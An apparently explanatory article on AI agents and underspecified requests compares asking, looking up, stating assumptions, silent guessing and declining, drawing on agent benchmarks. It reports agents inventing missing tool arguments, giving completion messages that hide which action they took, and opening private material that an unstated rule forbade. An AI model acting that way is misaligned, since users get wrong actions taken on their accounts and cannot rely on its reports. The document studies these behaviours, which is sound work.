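# Pausing to Ask the User or Guessing: How AI Agents Handle Missing Parameters

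## What it means for an agent to pause and ask

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. People use agents to write software, book travel and manage accounts, and they give instructions in everyday language, which leaves things out. If someone with three subscriptions writes "Cancel my subscription", the message doesn't specify which one to cancel. The agent can stop and ask the user, or choose one itself and carry on. Researchers and software companies disagree about which it should do and when, a disagreement that goes back to older work on user interfaces.

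### One request, six possible calls

The example comes from *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), which notes that the sentence could refer to several services, to a pause or a permanent end, and to different effective dates. Even if we ignore the dates, a user with a music plan, a storage plan and a news plan, each of which the provider can pause or end, leaves the agent with six possible actions, and the sentence doesn't specify which one to take. "Cancel" suggests ending a plan, but a person about to spend two months abroad might write it and be happier with a pause.

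*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and an agent for customer accounts can run the same way. A program puts the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, with a name and parameters. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message for the user.

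The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and keeps the state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. The distinction matters for asking questions because a model may be able to write a good question but run in a harness that cannot deliver it to the user.

For the subscription, the first tool call might list the user's plans. It needs only the account and returns three entries. The next call has to change a plan, and that tool has two required parameters: which plan, and whether to pause or end it. Suri and colleagues define a tool by its name, its parameters, the values each parameter may take, and the subset of parameters that a caller must supply. A draft call may leave some parameters blank, but every required one must have a value before the call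 is ready to run. In the example, both are underdetermined parameters, meaning that the action needs their values but the request and the available information do not fix them. A check against the tool's definition will catch a blank but not a wrong plan, because "storage" and "music" are both valid entries.

Blanks in a form are the most visible gaps in a request, but not the only ones. An input gap is missing data, such as which plan the user means. A goal gap is uncertainty about what the user wants, such as whether to stop paying for good or only for the summer. A constraint gap is an unspoken condition, such as the need to keep the family photos in the storage plan. A context gap is missing background that would make the request easier to understand, such as the user's complaint last week about the price of the music plan.

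### Five ways to respond

When an agent asks, the user sees a clarifying question, which seeks missing, ambiguous or conflicting information about the task, such as "You have music, storage and news plans. Which one do you want to cancel, and should I end it or pause it?" The agent then enters a pause, a saved state in which it takes no action that depends on the answer until the answer or some other defined event arrives. Nothing on the account changes in the meantime, but the agent can still do other work, such as fetching a copy of last month's invoice if the user also wanted one. Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for AI applications, includes a tool named "ask_user" that takes a question and two to five options, halts the turn, and lets it resume once the application sends back the answer.

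The agent can look up the missing value. It has already looked up the list of plans, and a second lookup might find an open support ticket about the music plan. The user isn't asked anything and gets the result slightly later. But lookups often supply only part of what the agent needs. The ticket may identify the plan without showing whether to pause or end it.

An agent can act on a stated assumption by picking a value, acting, and reporting the choice so that the user can correct it. For example, it might write, "I ended your music plan, since you wrote to us about its price. I can restore it if you meant another one." How useful the report is depends on whether the provider can restore the plan.

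The agent can also guess silently. The tool call may be identical to the one in the previous case, but the message now reads "I've cancelled your subscription." Anthropic separates the transcript of a run, where an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. A user normally sees only the message. After a silent guess, the message fits the right outcome and five wrong ones equally well, and the user may learn from the next bill which subscription was cancelled.

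The agent can also decline. The user then sees a refusal, preferably with a reason, and their account stays unchanged. Declining is appropriate for some requests that no answer from the user could fix. Suri and colleagues include infeasible requests in their tests, which would produce errors if the agent carried them out as written because of invalid parameters, conflicting constraints or impossible conditions. An example would be a request to end a plan that the provider has already closed. In practice, declining differs from asking because the agent doesn't wait for a reply.

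*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how far AI assistants support their users' control over their own affairs, mentions another option, which is to give the user a variety of information to sort through. This works well for advice but not for actions, because a user who asks for a cancellation wants only one version of it carried out.

In practice these responses overlap, and a lookup can become a guess without anyone noticing. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, illustrates this with an airline booking. The user wants the cheapest economy flights a day later but does not mention the cabin at the start. In the fully automated run, the agent looks up the booking, finds a business-class ticket, keeps that cabin and commits the change. The lookup correctly returned the cabin the user had, but the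 agent assumed it was the cabin the user wanted. In another run of the same task, the agent asks about the cabin, shows the flights it has found, gets permission and passes. The difference reflects the agent's setup as much as its judgement, because Wu and colleagues remove the tools for contacting the user in the automated setting.

### Questions, approvals, feedback and takeovers

An agent may involve a person for several reasons, including to ask a clarifying question, and software often uses the same pop-up for all of them. Wu and colleagues sort them into three channels. Clarification concerns the task's input, feedback concerns existing output, and control concerns the execution of an action. Control covers both approval, where the person permits or forbids what the agent is about to do, and takeover, where the person does it instead. Because the agent still acts after an approval but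 not after a takeover, it helps to treat the two separately, which gives four kinds of involvement.

| Kind | What the person supplies | In the subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Information the agent lacks | "Which plan do you mean?" |
| Approval request | Permission for a fully specified action | "I am about to end the storage plan today. Go ahead?" |
| Feedback | A judgement on existing work | "Your summary leaves out the renewal dates." |
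| Takeover | The action itself | The user opens the billing page and ends the plan by hand |

Wu and colleagues classify each event by its main effect on the task rather than its wording, and they apply their tests in a fixed order. An event is control if it determines whether, how or by whom an action happens. If not, it is feedback if it evaluates or corrects an existing plan or product. If neither applies, it is clarification if it seeks or supplies missing information. Asking which account to use is clarification, but asking the user to log in is control because it hands a step over to the user, even though it may look like a request for information.

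"Shall I cancel the music plan?" is hard to classify. It has the form of an approval request, and it counts as control under Wu and colleagues' ordering if the cancellation is already pending. But if the agent chose the music plan more or less at random from three plans, the question contains a guess, and a user in a hurry may say yes to "cancel" without noticing "music". In a strict approval request, the agent asks permission for an action that is already fully specified.

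Some experimental evidence supports treating clarification and control separately. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 35 tasks with sensitive or irreversible actions, opening one channel at a time. A second language model played the user and held the missing information. With only the control channel open, the agent never carried out a protected action without approval. With only clarification open, it stayed within what the user had authorised on 51% of the tasks. The perfect score is partly a result of the design, since the measure counts approvals and the control channel is built to deliver them. The 51% is more useful because it shows that an agent can ask what the user wants, get an answer, and still do something the user never authorised. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the size of the gap may not hold for current ones, but the difference between learning what the user wants and getting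 approval to act does not depend on the model.

### A planned path or an error

A control path is a planned route through a program. If asking the user a question is a first-class control path, the program has a named state for "waiting for an answer", a place to store the answer, and a way to continue from there. The alternative is to treat the missing value as an exception, an event that interrupts the program's normal flow and sends it to its error-handling code.

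When the plan-changing tool is missing two parameters, a program with a planned path for questions shows the question on the user's screen, marks the task as waiting, and fills both parameters from the reply "storage, end it". In a program without that path, the tool call fails with a missing-parameter error. The harness passes the error back to the model, which then guesses a value without telling the user because that is the quickest way to clear the error.

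Real systems differ in whether they report a pause as a failure. In Google Cloud's list of states for an agent's task, "input required" is an interrupted state, separate from "failed", which is final. Corti, another provider of agent software, has a state for tasks that pause until someone supplies a login. One of its two interfaces reports that state directly, while the other reports it as a failed task with an explanatory message.

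Programmers have disagreed about whether a user's refusal to answer should count as an error. ihrpr (2025) proposed a change to the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, that would let a tool ask the user questions midway through its work. One reviewer wanted the program to raise an exception whenever the user refused to answer. Another objected that exceptions are for exceptional circumstances and that a refusal is not one. The merged version returns "accept", "decline" and "cancel" as ordinary results.

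Codex uses a third arrangement. In the loop that Bolin describes, every turn ends with a message to the user, which may be a follow-up question. Asking a question therefore terminates the loop, just as finishing a job does. The user's reply starts a new turn with the conversation history attached, so the work can continue, but the loop itself doesn't mark whether the agent has finished or is waiting for an answer.

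### The dispute over asking

The first reason to ask is the harm a wrong action can do. The six possible calls have quite different consequences. Ending the storage plan when the user meant the news plan could lose their files, while a question would have taken a few seconds to answer. Suri and colleagues add that language models tend to invent missing arguments, which they attribute to training on next-word prediction, so an agent will not reliably stop to ask by default. Sturgeon and colleagues also favor asking because it leaves the decision to the person whose account it is. Their benchmark rewards assistants for asking when a request lacks crucial information, and deducts four points out of ten if the questions miss the most important unknown.

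But people delegate to avoid going through the options themselves, and a user who wanted to do that could have opened the billing page. An agent that asks about everything works like a slow form. Sturgeon and colleagues partly concede this, noting that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer one useful answer built on assumptions to a delay. Defenders of this view can also argue that a capable model infers most missing values correctly from the user's history and from ordinary habits, so many questions would only confirm what it had already inferred. Even Suri and colleagues, who want agents to ask, count needless questions about minor details among the faults of existing methods.

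Both concerns appear in Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Interface researchers were then divided between those who wanted software agents that act on the user's behalf and those who wanted better tools for people to operate directly. Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches and set out twelve principles for doing so. One is that a system uncertain about a user's intentions should be able to open a dialogue, while weighing the downside of "potentially bothering a user needlessly". Another is that designers should limit the harm from poor guesses. A third recommendation is "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is unsure.

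Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a program that read incoming email for signs of a meeting. It estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks to choose between doing nothing, asking, and going ahead. When it went ahead, it filled in a calendar entry and left it open for the user to edit and save, which would now be called a stated assumption. If it could not work out the day and time, it might show the relevant week and leave the rest to the user.

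LookOut's bad guesses did little harm, because the user landed in roughly the right part of the calendar and fixed the entry before saving. A subscription agent that has ended the wrong plan gives the user no such chance to correct it. But LookOut inferred its users' wishes with a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 sample messages, and a present-day language model can draw on far more. Since 1999, then, guesses have become better informed and mistakes potentially more harmful, and each side of the dispute can cite one of those changes. Which matters more depends on how often agents guess wrong when a value is missing, and on how much of the damage the user's answer would have prevented.

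## What guessing costs and what an answer recovers

Researchers measure the harm from a wrong guess by deleting part of the instructions for a task that an agent can already do, then running the agent again. If they also let the agent question someone who knows the deleted part, they can measure how much the answer helps. Some deletions make almost every attempt fail and others make no difference, so an average over all of them is of little use.

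### Deleting part of a task

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting information from complete tasks in three existing benchmarks. A language model first divides each task's instructions into segments, such as a filename or a date range, and labels them as goal, constraint, input or context information. It then scores each segment from 0 to 1 on criticality (how badly the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value) and guessability (how easily the agent could work out the right one). A segment's priority for deletion is its criticality multiplied by (1 − guessability). An output filename that the agent has no way to discover has a priority of 1, and a default that everyone would assume has a priority of 0.

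These scores are only a model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues also ran agents several times on each shortened task and classified the gap by the results. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end in different states, and benign if all attempts reach the same successful result. They discarded tasks that the deletion had turned into different but complete ones. For example, deleting the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users, which an agent can complete without asking for more information.

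The agents then attempted the incomplete tasks with and without a tool for asking questions. A simulated user, again a language model, answered questions about the deleted segments and told the agent to use its best judgement on anything else.

The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use tools from many outside services. Scores are pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the complete tasks. With one segment missing, it fell to 60.5% and regained 13.2 points by asking the user. With two missing, it fell to 38.7% and regained 41.9 points, probably because the user had more to tell. Opus therefore ended up higher with two segments missing (80.6%) than with one (73.7%), but the groups contain different tasks, 62 and 38 of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

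The starting score is perfect because Pu and colleagues only admitted MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. Without this filter, many failures would come from tasks that were too hard to begin with. But the filter also exaggerates the drop somewhat, since a model that solved a task once by luck may fail it next time with nothing missing. Pu and colleagues also chose the mix of gaps (50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign), so the overall score of 47% for Opus doesn't estimate how often agents fail on the incomplete requests people actually write.

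The results for each class are more useful:

| Gap on MCP-Atlas | Tasks | Opus 4.5 without asking | Opus 4.5 with asking | GPT-5.2 without asking | GPT-5.2 with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 70% | 14% | 76% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 77% | 53% | 63% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 85% |

The low scores for outcome-critical gaps follow from the definition of the class, but the improvement from asking doesn't. Opus gained 31 tasks overall by asking, 28 of them outcome-critical. On benign gaps, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with the tool for asking than without it, by two tasks.

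Pu and colleagues also divide the gain in pass@3 by the number of questions. Opus gained 0.15 points per question. With 100 tasks, one point is one task, so Opus needed about seven questions for each additional task it solved. GPT-5.2 gained almost the same number of tasks but only 0.07 points per question, because it asked in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Opus. Users would have answered about twice as many questions from GPT-5.2 for the same benefit.

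Asking more questions also brings diminishing returns within a single model. With a note describing the user as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions, and its checkpoint score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose by 16.7 points. With a note describing the user as in a live session and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. On average, the 142 extra questions added less than half as many points each as the first 124.

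Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 91% by asking. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs and gained nothing, but still scored 79%. It may have found much of the missing information in the codebase. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, none of the five models gained more than about seven points. An answer about a filename doesn't help much if the agent then gets stuck on the spreadsheet, and the agents solved few of these tasks even with complete instructions. Pu and colleagues had to select tasks by partial progress instead.

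Pass@3 also makes guessing look better than it is. Suppose an agent picks at random among the six calls that "Cancel my subscription" allows. It has a one in six (17%) chance of being right on a single attempt, but a 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts. A benchmark can reset the account between attempts and count the best one, whereas a customer gets only one attempt, on their real account.

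### Failing to finish and breaking an unstated rule

An agent can fail a task by not finishing it, or by finishing it through something the user would have forbidden. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. An agent succeeds only if it produces the required result through the required steps (completion) and stays within the rules (compliance).

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription but doesn't mention wanting to keep the family photos in the storage plan. If the agent can't tell which plan to cancel and gives up, completion fails, but the account is unchanged and the user can try again. If the agent cancels the storage plan, it has cancelled a subscription and reports that it is done, but compliance fails. The user may not notice until they look for the photos.

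The study, from October 2026, uses 48 tasks, each in seven conditions. In one condition, the instructions are complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here includes the data to use, so it covers both input gaps and context gaps. Five models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per task and condition, for 20,160 runs in total. The scoring always follows the complete instructions, including the parts the agent never saw.

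| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
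| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, goal gaps cut completion by 57.2 points and left compliance above 90%, while constraint gaps cut compliance by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. When constraints were missing rather than ambiguous, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. Measuring only completion would therefore make leaving out the rules look harmless. Context gaps also mostly lowered completion, and they used the most computation. Agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, an increase of more than 60%. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra tokens went to locating and comparing possible sources.

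The 73-point figure needs a large caveat because the instructions in these conditions do more than omit a rule. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete instructions forbid it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and aren't needed. The version with the constraint missing drops the ban and the warnings, and also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing, which invites it to open the validation packet. The ambiguous version keeps a ban on clearly secret material but describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. These results are good evidence that agents will read sensitive material when the instructions point them towards it, but much weaker evidence about what agents do when a rule is simply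 missing.

"Constraint" also means different things in the two benchmarks. For Pu and colleagues it includes thresholds (such as how many customers belong in a list of top customers), date ranges and methods. A wrong threshold produces a wrong list, so the task fails visibly. In that study Opus 4.5 scored 36.7% on MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing constraint and regained 40.8 points by asking. For Huang and colleagues a constraint is a limit on what the agent may do or read, and the finished invitation looks the same whether or not the agent opened the packet. The agent therefore gets no signal that it has gone wrong and has little reason to ask.

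### When a pause counts as a failure

Some runs count as incomplete in the table's completion scores even though the agent did what a careful agent should do. In one such run, a task about directory permissions, GLM-5.3 running in the Codex harness received no goal. It listed its tools, read the policy, and asked which permissions the user wanted and what final action to take, without creating anything.

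When the goal was missing, agents asked a question in nearly a third of all runs. Huang and colleagues break down 141 runs with a missing goal for GLM-5.3 paired with Codex. In 112 of them, the agent broke no rule but didn't finish the task. It had asked a question in 55 of those 112, or about half, so bad guesses don't account for all of the 57.2-point drop in completion.

No agent in the study received a reply, which means that the last column of the table is an estimate. To calculate it, Huang and colleagues leave the result of every run without a question as it is. They replace the result of every run with a question by the average of three runs in which the same model and harness did the same task with complete instructions. If C is 1 for a run that contains a question and 0 otherwise, J is its observed success, and F is the average success with complete instructions, the estimate is:

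(1 − C) × J + C × F

This calculation assumes that one question brings back everything that was missing, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. Neither assumption is likely to hold every time. A late answer can't undo what the agent has already done, and the calculation ignores any rules the agent broke and the tokens it spent before asking. But it also counts only the questions that agents actually asked, so it doesn't measure how much they would recover if they were better at asking.

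When constraints are missing, the estimated gain from answers is only 3.2 points because agents asked in just 4.9% of runs. In the few runs where they did ask, estimated success was 64.8%, so answers would have been valuable if agents had asked for them more often.

Counting pauses as failures also affects which system looks best. With the same models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, averaged over the six incomplete conditions. NullClaw trails Codex by 2.3 points on observed success but leads it by 6.4 on estimated success. An organisation that picked its harness from the observed scores would choose the one in which agents ask less often, even if its users would have been happy to answer.

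The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether vague instructions are better than none. In the table, missing information always lowers observed success more than ambiguous information does. Pu and colleagues found the opposite in a similar comparison with Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany. Pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted a segment and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that vague wording encourages confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may leave a gap that the agent can notice. Results from Huang and colleagues partly support this. Agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about an ambiguous one, and Huang and colleagues estimate that, with answers, the missing goal would have lowered success less. They found no such reversal for context or constraints.

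### Agents that chose when to ask

The most striking figures in favour of asking come from search agents. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent can answer only through a chain of searches. The researchers made some links in each chain ambiguous. One question originally asked about a game from the studio Pathea that won the bronze prize at a particular awards show. The rewritten version says only that the game "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue, and the later searches don't reveal the mistake.

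The comparison covers 146 ambiguous steps that all nine models reached. When an agent searched and then asked the simulated user, it got the step right 93.4% of the time. When it guessed instead, it was right 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% of the time after more than three. These results suggest that asking raises accuracy by almost 40 percentage points and that extra searching before a guess lowers it.

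The higher success rate after asking may not be due entirely to asking, because the agents chose when to ask. The difference appears within each of the nine models, so it isn't simply that better models ask more. But the steps at which a model asked may differ from the steps at which it guessed. Some of the ambiguities are factual errors, such as a question about the "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname for the Netherlands. A search for it finds nothing, so the error is obvious. Tao and colleagues report that agents often detect factual errors more easily than other ambiguities. If these steps also become easy once the user corrects the error, asking would have a higher success rate partly because agents asked at easier steps.

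The case against extra searching is weaker still. Agents search longer when a step is hard, so we would expect lower success after many searches even if every search helped. The difference in success averages under five points and is reversed for one of the nine models. Tao and colleagues also chose the three-search cutoff by looking at the runs in which guessing had worked. They argue plausibly that an agent that keeps searching has often already seen several candidates, so it has evidence that it should ask but doesn't act on it.

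An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only whether the agent asks. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran one in *InteractComp*, using 210 search questions. Each question describes an obscure answer using only features it shares with a famous one, so an agent that guesses tends to pick the famous one. The agent could put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who knew the remaining details. The best model, GPT-5, answered only 13.73% correctly when it was free to search, ask or answer. Forcing agents to ask before they answered raised accuracy from 14% to 40%. Allowing them 20 rounds instead of 5, without forcing them to ask, raised it only to 20%, because they barely used the extra rounds.

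This is solid evidence that asking improves answers, at least for questions like these. The size of the gain won't carry over to other settings, because the researchers reworked any question that two of their three test models could answer without asking, so guessing was bound to do badly. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. Even when forced to ask, the agents scored far below the 71.5% that the best model reached with all the information, so making them ask didn't ensure that they knew what to ask.

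Tao and colleagues also ran an experimental comparison, with a much more modest result than the 93.4%. They tested ten models with and without a reminder that questions might be ambiguous and that the agent should ask when necessary. The reminder roughly doubled the number of questions the agents asked, from about 0.55 to 1.05 per task. Accuracy on the whole chain rose from 28.6% to 33.7%, though it fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, accuracy rose by 27 to 40 points in the five models they tested. The reminder therefore recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to missing information.

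The MCP-Atlas results are also experimental, since the same agents did the same tasks with and without the tool for asking. Opus 4.5 gained 31 points from having the tool. The setup favours asking, mostly because the simulated user always knows the answer and replies at once.

### Reports that answer a different question

When a search question has one correct answer, a wrong guess shows up as a wrong answer, but a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations, can miss what the user wanted and still produce one that looks fine.

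Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, asked three junior researchers to use such an agent for two weeks and to rewrite their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a period or a population, but they also left out technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from three existing sets of research questions and graded the resulting reports against what the complete questions had asked for.

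On one of these sets, ResearchQA, removing all three kinds of information at once cut the three agents' scores by 60% to 65%. On the other two sets, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Removing only preferences usually made little difference. Wen and colleagues also checked two agents' citations on those other two sets and found no significant change in the share of cited documents that supported the claims. For one agent, that share was about half whether or not the question was complete. One question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its report's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

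Wen and colleagues sort the agents' behaviour into three classes: Ask, where the agent asks for clarification instead of answering; Assume, where it states an assumption and writes the report; and Unaware, where it shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. Unaware was the most common overall. On ResearchQA with all three kinds of information missing, it made up 74% of runs for GPT-5.4 with search tools, 87% for DR Tulu and 93% for Tongyi DeepResearch. GPT-5.4 asked in 18% of those runs, while the other two, which are smaller models trained for deep research, asked in about 1% or fewer.

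Stating an assumption was not associated with better reports. In three of the four conditions, the Assume runs lost more quality than the Unaware runs. This does not mean agents should leave their assumptions unstated, because each run was grouped by what the agent happened to do. The same was true of DiscoBench, but here the grouping probably makes the more careful behaviour look worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap when the question is really unclear and miss it when the missing detail is easy to infer. If so, the Assume runs contain the harder questions.

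### Gaps that agents fill correctly

Some evidence also supports the view that agents ask too much. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the models solved between 90% and 100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with benign gaps without asking anything, so a question about such a gap could recover almost nothing. Benign gaps were rare among the candidates, 15 out of 233 on TheAgentCompany, partly because the selection favoured segments that looked critical and hard to guess. Ordinary requests leave out many details that nobody would think to delete in an experiment, such as which language an invoice should be in.

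Wen and colleagues give the example of a research question about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. Without "moderate-to-severe" in the question, DR Tulu's report still covered the severe cases and kept its perfect score. In another question, replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84. This single case may be luck, but it shows that a less specific question doesn't always get a worse answer.

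In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements they haven't been given. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left some out of the instructions, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model satisfied the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, which are all long out of date, and current ones probably guess better.

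Yang and colleagues also found that models followed each requirement less reliably as the instructions grew longer, with losses of up to 19%. This weakens the case for specifying every detail in advance, whether the user volunteers the details or the agent asks for them.

But correct guesses were less stable than explicit instructions. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, even with the same instructions. Similarly, a subscription agent that correctly takes "cancel" to mean "at the end of the billing period" may start cancelling subscriptions immediately after a model update.

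If the agent stated its assumption, the customer would at least see such a change ("I ended your plan today") and could object. Wen and colleagues can't measure this benefit, since they grade the first report and no user gets to correct it. They show that stating an assumption doesn't make it right, but not how often a user who reads it would catch the mistake or how much work the agent would then have to redo.

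## Noticing that a parameter is undetermined

An agent has to notice that a parameter is undetermined before it can ask about it or tell the user what it assumed. The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly gave no sign of noticing undetermined parameters. Ordinary software can catch some of them by inspecting a tool call before it runs. Catching the rest depends on the model's judgement, which several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are designed to measure.

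### Four checks on a draft call

Before an agent acts on the request "Cancel my subscription", it can check its draft tool call in four steps. It starts with the tool, because the tool determines which parameters need values. If the provider has one tool for pausing plans and another for ending them, the agent has to work out which one the user wants before it can list which parameters are missing.

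Sometimes an agent's tools can't do what the user asks. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested voice assistants for car drivers on 240 tasks and made 90 of them impossible by removing a tool, one of its parameters or part of its results. In one example, the driver wants the fastest route to Paris, but the assistant no longer has the tool that finds routes. Asking the driver which route they want wouldn't help, so the assistant passes only if it admits that it can't look up routes.

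Once the tool is certain, the agent checks that every required parameter has a value. Ordinary code can do this by comparing the draft call with the tool's definition, or schema, without understanding the request at all. Suppose the user wants to end the news plan:

| Draft call | Schema check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End plan: (blank) | Rejects it | Nothing changes |
| End plan: "phone" | Rejects it, as there is no such plan | Nothing changes |
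| End plan: "storage" | Accepts it | The wrong plan ends |
| End plan: "news" | Accepts it | The right plan ends |

The check can't distinguish the last two calls because the schema contains nothing about what this user wants. Marking more parameters as required doesn't help, since a model that tends to guess will fill those in too. The check also misses optional parameters that should have been set. If the tool has an optional end date that defaults to today, a call without a date passes even if the user wanted to keep the plan until the end of the month.

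So the agent also has to check whether several values fit. For each value in the draft, it can check where the value came from and whether the same evidence would support a different one. "Storage" came from a list of three plans, and nothing in the request favours it over the other two. If the account had only one plan, an identical call would be fine. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes many gaps of this kind in its software tasks and database questions. One question refers to the "overall" rating, but the database has seven columns with similar rating labels. A query using any of them could run without an error.

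The last check is for conflicting instructions. "Cancel my storage plan but make sure I keep the photos in it" specifies one plan and one action, so the draft call has no blanks or competing values, but the provider may delete the photos when the plan ends. Another question in HiL-Bench is a request for statistics about schools in northern California, but it then names schools in southern California. An agent that follows only half of the request won't notice that a parameter is undetermined.

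A harness can run the schema check without the model, but the other three checks usually need it. The agent has to repeat these checks as it works, because a lookup can reveal new candidates or a new conflict.

### Why models fill the gap

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Juluan and colleagues (2025) analysed the errors in real users' instructions and built Noisy ToolBench, a benchmark that tests how models use tools when instructions are unclear. When a value was missing, the models tended to invent one. Like Suri and colleagues, Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-token prediction, the part of training in which a model learns to continue a text one small piece at a time. A tool call is also text, and after the words "end plan:", a model is much more likely to continue with the name of a plan than to drop the call and write to the user.

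This plausibly explains why models start out guessing. But language models generally begin with this kind of training and still differ widely in how often they notice a missing parameter, so their later training must matter a lot too.

Trinh and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Benchmarks such as SWE-Bench grade only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked and got an answer. If a test gives one point for a correct result and none for anything else, an agent that picks at random among the six possible cancellations scores a sixth of a point on average. An agent that asks when nobody is there to answer scores zero, which is how AM-Bench scored pauses.

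This argument is strongest for tests that accidentally leave out information. Trinh and colleagues also describe the standard benchmarks as fully specified, and an agent with complete instructions has nothing to guess. Those benchmarks mostly fail to teach agents to ask, which is less serious than rewarding them for guessing.

### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing a database query in the language SQL. Human annotators put three to five blockers into each task, which are gaps that prevent a correct solution, for a total of 1,131:

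- 42% are missing information. A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", and nothing defines "quick".
- 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that different users would define differently.
- 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

The answers exist only in a registry that the agent can't read, so the agent has to ask a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses a language model to compare the question with the registry. If the question targets a blocker, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the fixed reply "irrelevant question". This setup makes the results easy to reproduce, but it is stricter than a real colleague, who might respond to a vague question by asking what the problem is.

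Most of the blockers aren't apparent from the request. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the question tool but no way to inspect the database, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% with database access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often in the request itself. The agent usually finds the other kinds only when it opens the data. For example, "overall rating" seems clear until the agent sees that there are seven rating columns.

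"Cancel my subscription" is a complete request from a customer with one plan, but if the customer has three, the agent learns that the request is ambiguous only when it looks up the account. An agent that checks for missing parameters only once, when the user's message arrives, would therefore miss many of them.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

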